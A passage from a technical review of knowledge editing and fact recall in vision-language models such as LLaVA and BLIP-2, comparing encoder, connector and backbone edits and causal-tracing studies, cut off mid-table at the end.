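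Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *M2Edit*, compared the sites with one editing method throughout, called MLE. It changes the output matrix $W$ of a chosen layer to a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert \hat{W}k_i - z_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \hat{W} - W \rVert^2,$$

where $k_i$ is an input to the layer, $z_i$ the output that would lead to the new answer, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the old weights. With a single pair, the solution is

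$$\hat{W} - W = \frac{(z - Wk)\,k^\top}{\lambda + k^\top k}.$$

This is the rank-one edit from the connector example with $\lambda$ added to the denominator, which makes the change smaller.

To choose which layers to edit, Zhou and colleagues grouped training examples into 50 clusters and tried edits at different layers on the example at the centre of each. A new edit uses the layers that worked best for the nearest cluster. Their full method edits all three parts of the model, but they also tested editing each part alone on BLIP-2. Editing the backbone worked best for all three kinds of knowledge in their dataset. Its lead was smallest for entities (such as making the model call a capybara a koala) and largest for actions (such as what a pictured person is doing).

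Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the backbone stores most knowledge about actions, while knowledge about entities is more spread out. But the experiment measures where an edit works, which may not be where the knowledge is stored. The scoring also left out the encoder's main advantage, which is that editing it is guaranteed not to change text-only answers. Zhou and colleagues combined reliability, two kinds of generality and locality in one score, but tested locality only on questions with images.

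### Damage to other images

Images of very different things share features such as edges, colours and textures, so an update for one kind of image can harm performance on another. Panos and colleagues' results for traffic signs show that the harm can be severe. The table gives LLaVA-1.5's accuracy after they trained the encoder with the CLIP loss on 50 images of each type of sign.

| Encoder update | Traffic signs | Satellite images | Animals | Aircraft |
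|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 76.1 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| All weights | 79.0 | 23.5 | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| LoRA | 78.7 | 24.2 | 62.1 | 47.4 |
| LoRSU | 85.3 | 61.4 | 81.9 | 60.5 |

Updating all the encoder's weights for traffic signs almost wiped out the model's ability to classify satellite images, a five-option task where guessing scores 20%. LoRSU prevented most of the damage on other datasets but still lost 14.7 points on satellite images. Its average change over all nine other datasets was only −1.3 points, which hides the large satellite loss among slight overall improvement on the other eight. Someone who tests an edited encoder on only a few familiar kinds of image could easily miss such a loss.

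The depth of the edit affects how the damage spreads. Unlike LLaVA's connector, the encoder mixes patches through attention, so a change at one patch in an early layer can reach every patch by the last layer.

Another risk is that the new features can separate two classes better but be harder for the backbone to use. The connector and backbone were trained on the old encoder's features, and they stay frozen during the edit. Panos and colleagues suggest that the answer loss helps because it fits the encoder to the frozen language model.

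Their satellite results partly support this. Training the encoder on satellite images with plain LoRA lowered accuracy on those same images by 14.5 points with the CLIP loss but raised it by 1.7 with the answer loss. Forgetting between rounds explains part of the fall, since each round covered only two of the ten types of land. For activities at home, however, the CLIP loss raised accuracy by 18.2 points and the answer loss lowered it by 1.6.

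### When two things look alike to the encoder

The strongest reason to edit the encoder is that later modules can't recover a distinction it has lost. Suppose a photo of the Space Needle, $i_1$, and one of the CN Tower, $i_2$, produce exactly the same features, so that $f(i_1) = f(i_2)$. Then for every question $x$,

$$g\big(p(f(i_1)), h(x)\big) = g\big(p(f(i_2)), h(x)\big).$$

This holds for any connector $p$ and any backbone $g$, including edited ones. If an edit to either makes the model answer "Seattle" for the Space Needle, the model will also answer "Seattle" for the CN Tower.

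Real features are rarely identical, but a similar limit applies when they overlap. Let $P$ be the distribution of features from photos of one tower and $Q$ the distribution for the other. If both towers are equally common and the question gives no hint, the best accuracy that any later module can reach is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With a distance of 0.2, no edit to the connector or backbone can identify more than 60% of the photos correctly. Only a change to the encoder can increase the distance.

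It is much harder to show that a real encoder has lost a distinction. MMVP, one of Panos and colleagues' test sets, consists of images that look clearly different but have similar CLIP summary vectors. LLaVA's connector receives 576 patch vectors per image instead of one summary vector, and these may still contain the difference. LLaVA-1.5 has trouble with these images, scoring 58.0% on MMVP, but the score doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

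The home activities are a better case. LLaVA-1.5 scored 53.1% on stills from real home videos but 91.1% on generated pictures of similar activities. The backbone can evidently name the activities, so the problem lies in how the model processes the real footage. Yet updating only the backbone raised the score by 9.9 points. The unedited encoder's features must therefore have contained some useful information that the backbone had not used. LoRSU's larger gains suggest that better features helped further.

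The pattern was similar for aircraft types, which often differ only in small details. Updating the backbone gained 4.6 points and updating the encoder with LoRSU gained up to 8.9, but applying LoRA to the encoder, connector and backbone together gained 17.9.

The image encoder's existing features may already be good enough to tell individual people apart. *AIM* (2026), a study of how to make models forget particular people, trained both the encoder and the backbone of one LLaVA model on those people, but only the backbone of another LLaVA model and a Qwen3-VL model. In all three, questions about identity clustered by person, a pattern almost absent from LLaVA before the training. The backbone could therefore learn to distinguish these people without any change to the encoder.

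## Editing the connector

The claim that the vision side of a model is harder to edit than the language backbone goes back to MMEdit, whose "vision module" was a connector. The evidence for this claim comes mainly from one editing method, MEND. With ordinary fine-tuning, connector edits were about as reliable as backbone edits in MMEdit and in most later papers, though backbone edits did clearly better on one harder benchmark for some kinds of knowledge.

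### The comparison in MMEdit

Cheng and colleagues used fine-tuning, KE and MEND to compare connector and backbone edits in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. All three methods let the editor choose which weights to change.

Their main result was that MEND reached 99.4% reliability in BLIP-2's language model (measured by token accuracy; 98.5% by exact match) but only 65.2% in its vision module. They concluded that the vision module is harder to edit, partly because editing the connector affects the output less directly than editing the last layer. They also suggested that knowledge from different modalities may be stored in separate parameters, and that the backbone matters more because it has so many parameters.

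Their fine-tuning results look quite different. The table gives the scores for both of MMEdit's tasks, answering visual questions and writing captions.

| Score (%) | BLIP-2, questions | BLIP-2, captions | MiniGPT-4, questions | MiniGPT-4, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, connector | 60.6 | 18.9 | 36.3 | 3.1 |
| Exact match, backbone | 57.7 | 16.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Token accuracy, connector | 61.0 | 79.3 | 72.5 | 60.8 |
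| Token accuracy, backbone | 58.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 | 65.4 |
| Image locality, connector | 8.5 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Image locality, backbone | 3.1 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

The connector was more reliable in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest gap, 36.3% against 0.1%, nearly disappears under token-level scoring.

These results show that the large gap found with MEND doesn't carry over to fine-tuning. They don't prove that connectors are easier to edit, because Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 iterations for the connector and 20,000 for the backbone. Neither site gave a usable edit, since editing either one changed the answers to more than 80% of unrelated image questions.

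### Later fine-tuning results

VLKEB is the most closely matched test. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the connector and the last backbone layer of BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps.

| Score (%) | BLIP-2 connector | BLIP-2 backbone | MiniGPT-4 connector | MiniGPT-4 backbone | LLaVA-1.5 connector | LLaVA-1.5 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
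| Reliability | 99.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Text generality | 96.7 | 99.1 | 84.9 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Image generality | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Image locality | 5.3 | 19.9 | 20.3 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 29.2 |

Every edit was almost perfectly reliable, so the test doesn't show which of the two sites is harder to edit. However, 10 to 15 steps were enough to make a connector edit work. The edits also carried over to other photos of the same entity, which Huang and colleagues' encoder edits often failed to do. MiniGPT-4 was the only model in which the connector edit clearly worked less well on rephrased questions.

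The number of weights doesn't seem to affect reliability much either. LLaVA-1.5's connector has about 21 million weights and one layer of its backbone has about 202 million, but editing the connector was just as reliable.

*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* introduces FGVEdit, a benchmark whose images contain several objects. On BLIP-2, fine-tuning the vision side reached 99.7% reliability and fine-tuning the backbone reached 100.0%. Both reached 93.4% on MiniGPT-4, and the supplement shows them within two points of each other on LLaVA-NeXT. The vision-side edit on LLaVA-NeXT probably tuned the connector, because these baselines run on Huang and colleagues' code, which tunes the connector in its settings for LLaVA-1.5.

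*MMKE-Bench* (2025) is harder and best supports the claim. Its edits are descriptions in ordinary language instead of short answers. For example, one edit pairs an image of a football referee's substitution signal with a description that calls it the offside signal and changes the rule about where play restarts. The table shows token accuracy on questions with the edited image.

| Kind of edit | BLIP-2 connector | BLIP-2 backbone | MiniGPT-4 connector | MiniGPT-4 backbone | LLaVA-1.5 connector | LLaVA-1.5 backbone |
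|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 27.5 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| Gestures, actions and similar | 35.8 | 30.8 | 46.5 | 44.9 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| Facts about the user's own things | 17.2 | 27.3 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 40.2 | 47.8 |

The backbone was ahead by 7 to 11 points for entities on all three models, and it was also ahead for personal facts, such as a user's habits with a toy. The connector was slightly ahead for gestures and actions, perhaps because these edits depend more on what the picture shows.

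However, the connector's lead is fragile. On a second image of the same gesture or action, the connector kept its lead only in BLIP-2. In a separate *MMKE-Bench* experiment on repeated edits, LLaVA-1.5 started at 44.5% after a connector edit of this kind and 49.4% after a backbone edit, which reverses the order in the table.

### Two baselines that barely edited the model

*DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on editing hidden states, reports another pair of fine-tuning baselines. On MMEdit's visual questions, BLIP-2 scored 24.0% after vision-side fine-tuning and 24.9% after backbone fine-tuning. LLaVA-1.5 scored 31.7% and 31.8%. These results look like independent evidence that the two sites are equally hard to edit.

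This result is not good evidence, and it isn't independent, because the same numbers, to the second decimal place, appear in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing* (2024), which introduced an editor called VisEdit. It is also unclear which module the vision-side edit changed. Both papers describe it as fine-tuning the visual encoder, but the VisEdit paper also states that its baselines follow Cheng and colleagues' settings, which tune the Q-Former.

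More importantly, both edits seem to have done very little, so comparing them can't show which site is harder to edit. Image locality was between 88% and 93%, compared with 3% to 16% in Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning results. The VisEdit paper also tested its own editor on LLaVA-1.5 after removing the component that inserts the new information. Without that component the editor can hardly edit at all, yet the model scored 33.8%, slightly more than after either kind of fine-tuning. MMEdit's questions are ones that BLIP-2 got wrong, so an unedited LLaVA can get some of them right.

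### Why the same edit scores 24% in one paper and 99% in another

The next table compares fine-tuning results for BLIP-2 alone.

| Source | Vision-side reliability | Backbone reliability | Vision-side image locality | Backbone image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, visual questions | 60.6 | 57.7 | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, visual questions | 24.0 | 24.9 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
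| Huang and colleagues | 99.3 | 99.8 | 5.3 | 19.9 |
| *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* | 99.7 | 100.0 | not measured | not measured |
| *MMKE-Bench*, average | 26.8 | 31.3 | 9.0 | 20.4 |

Reliability varies by about 75 points between papers but by less than 5 points between editing sites within any one paper. Some of the variation between papers comes from the test items. Edits in *MMKE-Bench* were unreliable even though they changed most answers to other image questions, so its low scores reflect difficult test items more than weak edits.

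The difference between the first two rows must come from how the two groups trained or evaluated the models. Both rows use the same model and the same benchmark, and scoring can't explain the difference because exact match and token accuracy differ by less than half a point in Cheng and colleagues' results for these questions.

The optimiser is one possibility. Cheng and colleagues used averaged stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00001. Huang and colleagues used AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for BLIP-2 and 0.0001 for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. For a weight with gradient $g$ and a learning rate $\eta$, the first step of each method is roughly

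$$\Delta w_{\text{SGD}} = -\eta g, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{AdamW}} \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

leaving out AdamW's small extra term that shrinks the weights. AdamW divides the gradient by an estimate of its own size, so even a weight with a tiny gradient moves by about $\eta$.

Suppose $g = 0.01$. One step with Cheng and colleagues' settings moves the weight by 0.0000001, while one AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.0001 moves it by 0.0001, 1,000 times as far. If the gradient stayed constant, 15 AdamW steps would move the weight as far as 15,000 of Cheng and colleagues' steps, close to the 20,000 iterations they allowed for the backbone. Someone who copied their optimiser and learning rate but stopped after a few dozen steps would leave the model almost unchanged, giving low reliability and high image locality, as in the second row. The VisEdit paper doesn't give the number of steps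 for its fine-tuning baselines, so this explanation is a guess.

The formulas also show why equal learning rates don't guarantee a fair comparison of editing sites. With gradient descent, the weights change more in the module with larger gradients. With AdamW, the weights in both modules change by similar amounts at first, but the same size of change can affect the answer much more in one module than in the other.

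### Does a connector edit have less effect?

If Cheng and colleagues are right that a connector edit has less effect on the model, fine-tuning the connector should be less reliable than fine-tuning the backbone but should also change other answers about images less.

Only the results for entities and personal facts in *MMKE-Bench* fit the first prediction. The second has less support. In Huang and colleagues' matched tests, connector edits had lower image locality than backbone edits on all three models, by 10 to 15 points. *MMKE-Bench* also found lower average image locality for the connector on the same three models. In Cheng and colleagues' own results, connector edits did less damage in BLIP-2 but more in MiniGPT-4.

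Connector edits also interfere more with other questions about the edited image. FGVEdit measures this with a specificity score, which averages how often the edited model correctly answers questions that the edit should affect and how often it keeps its old answers to questions that the edit should not affect. For example, an edit about the colour of a fire hydrant should affect a question comparing the hydrant's colour with Christmas colours, but not a question about a traffic cone in the same picture.

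Specificity was lower after vision-side edits on all three models: 16.6% against 24.2% on BLIP-2, 30.5% against 35.0% on MiniGPT-4, and 19.3% against 21.8% on LLaVA-NeXT. This is expected from the models' design, in which every question about an image uses the same visual tokens.

An edit far from the output can still have a strong effect. A change to the visual tokens passes through every layer of the backbone, which can amplify or reduce it. A last-layer edit is more direct, but it can only change what that layer adds.

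The effect of later edits is less consistent. Huang and colleagues made one edit, then ten more, and tested the first one again.

| Reliability (%) | BLIP-2 connector | BLIP-2 backbone | MiniGPT-4 connector | MiniGPT-4 backbone | LLaVA-1.5 connector | LLaVA-1.5 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the edit | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| After 10 more edits | 28.0 | 57.5 | 45.5 | 74.5 | 95.6 | 88.6 |
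| After 100 more edits | 30.8 | 47.2 | 40.1 | 62.8 | 69.6 | 72.3 |

Edits to the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 faded quickly. Edits to LLaVA-1.5's MLP connector lasted much longer, and at first they held up better than edits to its backbone. LLaVA-1.5's connector is smaller, which might explain the difference from the other two models, but LLaVA-1.5 also received fewer training steps per edit and has a different image encoder.

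LLaVA-1.5's connector did less well in *MMKE-Bench*. After three more edits about gestures and actions, the reliability of the first edit fell from 44.5% to 34.1% in the connector, but only from 49.4% to 46.7% in the backbone. Anyone planning many connector edits should test how long they last on the same model and kind of knowledge.

### Why MEND may struggle in a connector

MEND differs from fine-tuning in ways that could make connectors harder for it. For a weight matrix $W$ that receives the input $u_t$ at position $t$, the gradient of the loss is a sum over positions,

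$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \delta_t u_t^\top,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the gradient at the matrix's output. MEND's network transforms each pair $(u_t, \delta_t)$ into a new pair, and the new pairs together give the weight change.

In the last MLP block of the backbone, the output at each position affects only the token predicted from that position. If the target answer is a single token, the weight gradient, which is a sum over positions, has only one non-zero term. The backbone reads all of the visual tokens the connector produces, so the connector's gradient can have 32 non-zero terms in BLIP-2 and 576 in LLaVA-1.5. MEND transforms these terms separately, although their effects on the answer combine inside the backbone.

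MEND also makes its whole change in one step, so it cannot correct the edit if the backbone responds to the new visual tokens in an unexpected way. Fine-tuning recalculates the gradient after every step and can adjust. Cheng and colleagues' point about directness may therefore be right for MEND, even though it fails as a general rule.

A second possible cause is MEND's training objective, which rewards the new answer and penalises changes to unrelated ones. Fine-tuning, as these benchmarks use it, has no such penalty, so it can reach high reliability in the connector at the expense of image locality, as it did in Huang and colleagues' tests. MEND's connector edit has to change one image's answer while preserving the others. Its reliability may have been only 65.2% because a stronger edit would have changed too many unrelated answers.

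Tuning could also have contributed. Cheng and colleagues list one set of MEND hyperparameters for each model and task, with 20,000 iterations and a learning rate of 0.000001. They list no separate settings for the connector, and values that suit the last layers of a language model may not suit a Q-Former.

Huang and colleagues' backbone results show how much the editing method matters. They applied MEND to the last three layers and fine-tuned only the last layer.

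| Image locality (%) | BLIP-2 | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, connector | 5.3 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning, backbone | 19.9 | 35.4 | 29.2 |
| MEND, backbone | 89.1 | 92.7 | 90.1 |

All of these edits had a reliability above 98%. Image locality depended much more on the editing method than on where the edit was made. Moving fine-tuning from the connector to the backbone raised image locality by 10 to 15 points, while replacing fine-tuning with MEND in the backbone raised it by 57 to 69 points.

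To find out whether connectors are harder to edit precisely, researchers would need to tune MEND separately for each site and compare image locality at the same reliability. If the connector still did worse, the site would more likely be the cause. Cheng and colleagues' headline figures of 99.4% and 65.2% don't answer this question because they measure only reliability.

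## Where the language backbone recalls facts about a pictured entity

A model may identify the Space Needle in a photo and answer "Seattle" when asked in text where the tower is, yet name the wrong city when asked about the photo. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) calls a fact unrecallable when the model names the entity correctly and gets the question wrong, but gets it right once the question includes the entity's name.

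To explain such failures, researchers have looked for the backbone layers that recall facts about pictured entities. Two studies of LLaVA seem to disagree about the role of the early layers. Basu and colleagues found that the first few layers matter most. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, found that LLaVA makes little use of its early layers to recall these facts, because it recognises the entity too late. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the two groups traced the model.

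### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures how much one internal value contributes to an answer. Meng and colleagues developed it for facts in text-only models, where it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Which city is the Space Needle in?" The researcher stores all internal values and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
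3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one value, at layer $l$ and position $k$, with its clean version.

The indirect effect of that value is

$$\text{IE}_{k,l} = P_{\text{restored}(k,l)}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

If the probability is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 in the restored run, the indirect effect is 0.33, or 60% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Restoring one layer often has little effect, so researchers usually restore a window of neighbouring layers together.

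Two sites tend to be important when text-only models recall a fact about an entity. One is in the MLP blocks of the early-to-middle layers, at the last token of the entity's name. The other is in the attention blocks of the upper layers, at the position where the model produces its answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found both sites in all four models it traced. The usual interpretation is that the MLP blocks add facts about the entity to the representation of its name, and attention later carries the relevant fact to the answer position.

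Traces of single questions are unstable and can change with the wording. In a text-only model, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Seattle" to layer 18 with the wording "The Space Needle is located in downtown" but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. Averages over many questions are more reliable, but a difference of a few layers still needs careful interpretation.

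### Tracing a question about a picture

A question about a picture doesn't name the entity, so there is no name to corrupt. Basu and colleagues first added noise to all 576 visual tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". Restoring even ten layers together did not recover the answer, probably because too many other positions were still corrupted.

Their solution, MultimodalCausalTrace, changes only the words:

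1. **Clean run.** The model receives a photo of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The researcher records the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** The photo stays the same, but "Taj Mahal" replaces "this building". The model no longer needs the photo to answer, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The researcher copies the output of an MLP or attention block from the clean run into the corrupted run, at one position and for one layer or window of layers.
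4. **Indirect effect.** The researcher subtracts the corrupted probability of "Seattle" from the restored one, then repeats the procedure for other layers and positions.

Basu and colleagues applied this method to 9,700 questions. In LLaVA-7B, the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects, at the words that refer to the picture. In its text-only counterpart, Vicuna-7B, the important MLP blocks were in layers 4 to 7. Restoring a single layer produced an effect in LLaVA, while Vicuna needed a window of five layers. A second vision-language model, based on the small language model Phi-2, also relied on early layers.

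Questions with an extra condition, such as "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006", involved more layers. For the words that state the condition ("2006"), Basu and colleagues had to restore at least six layers together, and both early and middle layers mattered.

They then measured how information moves between positions. The attention contribution from position $j$ to position $i$ in one layer is

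$$a_{ij} = \sum_h A^{(h)}_{ij}\, O^{(h)} V^{(h)} x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at $j$, $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the weight that attention head $h$ gives it, and the matrices $V^{(h)}$ and $O^{(h)}$ determine what the head copies. The first attention layer moved the most from the image to the last token of "this building", mainly from visual tokens 540 to 576. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then moved the most from that token to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

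The contributions in layers 16 and 17 were larger when LLaVA answered correctly. They predicted whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's confidence was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.76.

Surprisingly, the last 36 or so visual tokens matter most. LLaVA's visual tokens form a grid of 24 by 24 patches. If they are in reading order, the last 36 cover the bottom row and a half of the picture, which in a photo of the Space Needle would probably show the ground. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens summarise the image information relevant to the question. They could hold a summary of the image, but it would be the same for every question. Alternatively, these tokens may get more attention because they are closest to the question. The contribution measures how much information attention moves, but not whether that information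 identifies the building.

### Does restoring the phrase just undo the replacement?

MultimodalCausalTrace leaves the photo unchanged in every run, which limits what it can detect. In LLaVA the question normally follows the image, so replacing "this building" has no effect on the hidden states at image positions. For every image position $k$ and layer $l$,

$$h^{\text{clean}}_{k,l} = h^{\text{corrupted}}_{k,l}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{IE}_{k,l} = 0.$$

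The model could do all its recognition at image positions, and this method would still report no effect there.

The opposite problem occurs at the replaced words. Restoring the input vectors of "this building" would make the corrupted run identical to the clean run, so the measured effect would be the largest possible even though the method had not located any knowledge.

Basu and colleagues instead restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks, so the residual stream still contained the vectors for "Taj Mahal". But in the first few layers, an MLP block's output probably depends mostly on the word at that position. Restoring it may bring back part of the meaning "the building in the picture", and later layers could then use the photo as usual. The early layers would then score highly even if they stored no facts about the Space Needle.

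The same problem affects the comparison with the text-only model. The corrupted words in that model are the entity's name, which determines the answer, while in LLaVA they are "this building", which could refer to any building. The results for layers 1 to 4 and layers 4 to 7 therefore come from corrupting words with different roles.

A test with a second photo could separate the two explanations. A researcher would ask about "this building" with a photo of the Eiffel Tower, then copy the early MLP outputs from that run into the corrupted run with the Space Needle photo. The answer "Paris" would mean that the copied outputs carry the building's identity or facts about it, while "Seattle" would mean that they only direct the model to whatever is in the picture. Basu and colleagues do not report this test.

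Two of their other results support a role for early layers. The first attention layer moves some information from the image to the phrase, which the early MLP blocks could then process. Their editing method, MultEdit, also worked best in early layers, though that doesn't show where recall normally happens.

### Recall as a two-hop problem

Venhoff and colleagues describe recall from an image as two hops, in which the model first forms a representation of the entity and then uses it to recall the fact. When a question contains the words "Space Needle", the early MLP blocks can start recalling facts immediately. But when the model identifies a pictured building only in the middle layers, the early blocks have already run and can't be used again for the same tokens.

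To measure the effect, Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write questions about entities pictured on Wikipedia. They discarded questions where the vision-language model couldn't name the entity, and continued until each model had answered 1,000 valid ones. They gave the text-only backbone the entity's name instead of the image. Some models had no separate backbone because they were trained on images and text from the start, so their text score comes from the same model reading the name.

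The table shows accuracy for nine of the 14 models. The last two columns show accuracy when the model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before its answer.

| Model | Name in text (%) | Image (%) | Name, with reasoning (%) | Image, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
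| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models recalled facts less well from images than from text. The gap was large in the four LLaVA models, which lost 11 to 18 points, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only two, which could be due to chance with 1,000 questions.

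### Which layers LLaVA uses

Venhoff and colleagues compared the layers involved using attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing. They added noise to the visual tokens or, in the text-only backbone, to the entity's name. They then measured how far the model's prediction moved, using the KL divergence $L$ between the next-token probabilities of the clean and noised runs.

Full causal tracing would need a separate run for every restored value. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. If $H$ is the output of a block and $G$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $H$ in the corrupted run, then restoring $H$ changes $L$ by about

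$$\Delta L \approx G \cdot (H^{\text{clean}} - H^{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Venhoff and colleagues took the absolute value of this product at each position and averaged the results over 100 questions the model had answered correctly.

The text-only backbones showed the two familiar sites: early layers at the entity's name, and middle-to-late layers at the last position. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both sites when they received an image, but the three LLaVA models tested showed only the later one.

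Because all these answers were correct, the result also shows that LLaVA can sometimes recall a fact without relying much on the early site. Because the score uses an absolute value, a high score means that the prediction is sensitive to a block's output, but not necessarily that restoring the output would help.

Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the entity representations themselves. They took 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet classes and asked a factual question about each. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states over the question's tokens and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the class from this average. In the LLaVA models, the probes' accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers, but in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was high from the first layers.

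LLaVA's early layers may still contain information about the entity despite the poor early results. Each probe had only 500 training pictures, or about ten per class, and averaging over the whole question could hide information held at one token. But the same procedure worked in the early layers of the other two models, so the difference between model families is more convincing than any single LLaVA score. Hints in the wording of the questions can't easily explain the difference, because LLaVA received the same questions.

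A more important limit is that the classes were general categories. Recognising a particular building or person may take more layers, even in Gemma and Qwen.

### Supplying the missing early outputs

If LLaVA fails because its early layers never process the entity's name, supplying those layers' missing outputs should help. Venhoff and colleagues tested this on three LLaVA models, using 100 questions for each that the model had answered wrongly but its original text-only backbone had answered correctly.

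They ran the backbone with the entity's name and stored the outputs of its early MLP blocks at the name's tokens. The vision-language model's input doesn't include the name, so they had to choose where to insert the outputs. For each possible position, they used gradients to estimate how far inserting the outputs there would move the prediction towards the backbone's answer, then chose the position with the highest estimate.

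On average, this recovered 35% of the accuracy gap. Inserting the outputs at random positions recovered 16%. Back-patching, which copies hidden states at image positions from later layers into earlier ones and runs the model again, recovered 13%.

The comparison between 35% and 16% probably overstates the importance of the early outputs. The backbone's answer was correct in every test case, so the search for a position used information about the correct answer, while the random baseline did not. The researchers also chose the best-performing range of layers for their final results.

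The inserted outputs may also already contain the fact. If early MLP blocks add "Seattle" to the representation of "Space Needle", inserting their outputs supplies part of the answer. The experiment shows that LLaVA's later layers can use these outputs, but not that LLaVA would produce them itself if it recognised the entity sooner. Inserting them also left about two thirds of the gap.

Written reasoning is a less artificial test. Once a model has written "Space Needle", the name is part of its input for the next tokens, and the early layers can process it like any other name. Reasoning closed more than half of the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B and all of it for Pixtral-12B. But it also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from images by 15 points, although that model already had early entity representations. So reasoning must also help in other ways, and a gain from it doesn't prove that late recognition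 caused the original error.

### Recognising the entity and passing on its identity

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, had already found a similar gap. They built PopVQA, a set of questions about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and tested each model only on entities it could name. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when the entity was named in text and 27.6% when it was shown in an image. When asked for the name of someone's spouse or parent, the model often gave the name of the person in the picture, as if it had identified the person but not recalled the relative.

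To find when the identity leaves the image positions, Cohen and colleagues ran the model on two pictures and swapped the hidden states at all image positions at one layer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a swap at any layer up to 14 always made the model name the entity in the inserted picture. From about layer 20, the model usually still named the original entity, apparently because the text positions had already received the identity and no longer depended on the image positions.

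Blocking attention from text positions to image positions gave a similar result. Blocking it only in the last third of the layers barely affected recognition, but blocking it throughout the second half destroyed recognition. The effect changed most sharply when the blocking started between layers 15 and 20.

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether late recognition causes the gap, using two versions of LLaVA-MORE with the same type of backbone but different image encoders, CLIP and SigLIP. They held the hidden states at image positions fixed from an early layer until layer 20. They counted an entity as identified early if the model could still name it.

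| Encoder | When identified | Image accuracy (%) | Text accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | early | 26.0 | 44.2 | 18.2 |
| CLIP | late | 19.2 | 34.7 | 15.4 |
| SigLIP | early | 23.4 | 41.7 | 18.3 |
| SigLIP | late | 16.8 | 33.8 | 17.0 |

The gap was slightly larger for entities identified early, whereas it should be smaller if late recognition at image positions caused it. Accuracy on these entities was higher both with images and with text, which suggests that the models knew more about them.

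Cohen and colleagues propose that the entity's identity is present at image positions early on, but attention moves it to the question positions too late. This version of the two-hop account fits their results better, and it is also compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' probes, which were applied only at question positions.

Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, checked that each model could identify the pictured object and answer the question when it contained the object's name. Average accuracy was still only 42.1% from images, compared with 84.7% from text alone. They then converted the hidden state at LLaVA's last position into word probabilities after every layer. The answer gained probability mostly in layers 15 to 25 when recall succeeded, and answers that gained most of their probability later were often wrong. This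 is a correlation, so the delay could be a symptom of weak recall rather than its cause.

### Reconciling the early and late results

The experiments on LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters changed different inputs and measured different things.

| Experiment | What it changes | What it measures | Important layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, tracing | words such as "this building" | effect of restoring early outputs at those words | MLP layers 1–4 |
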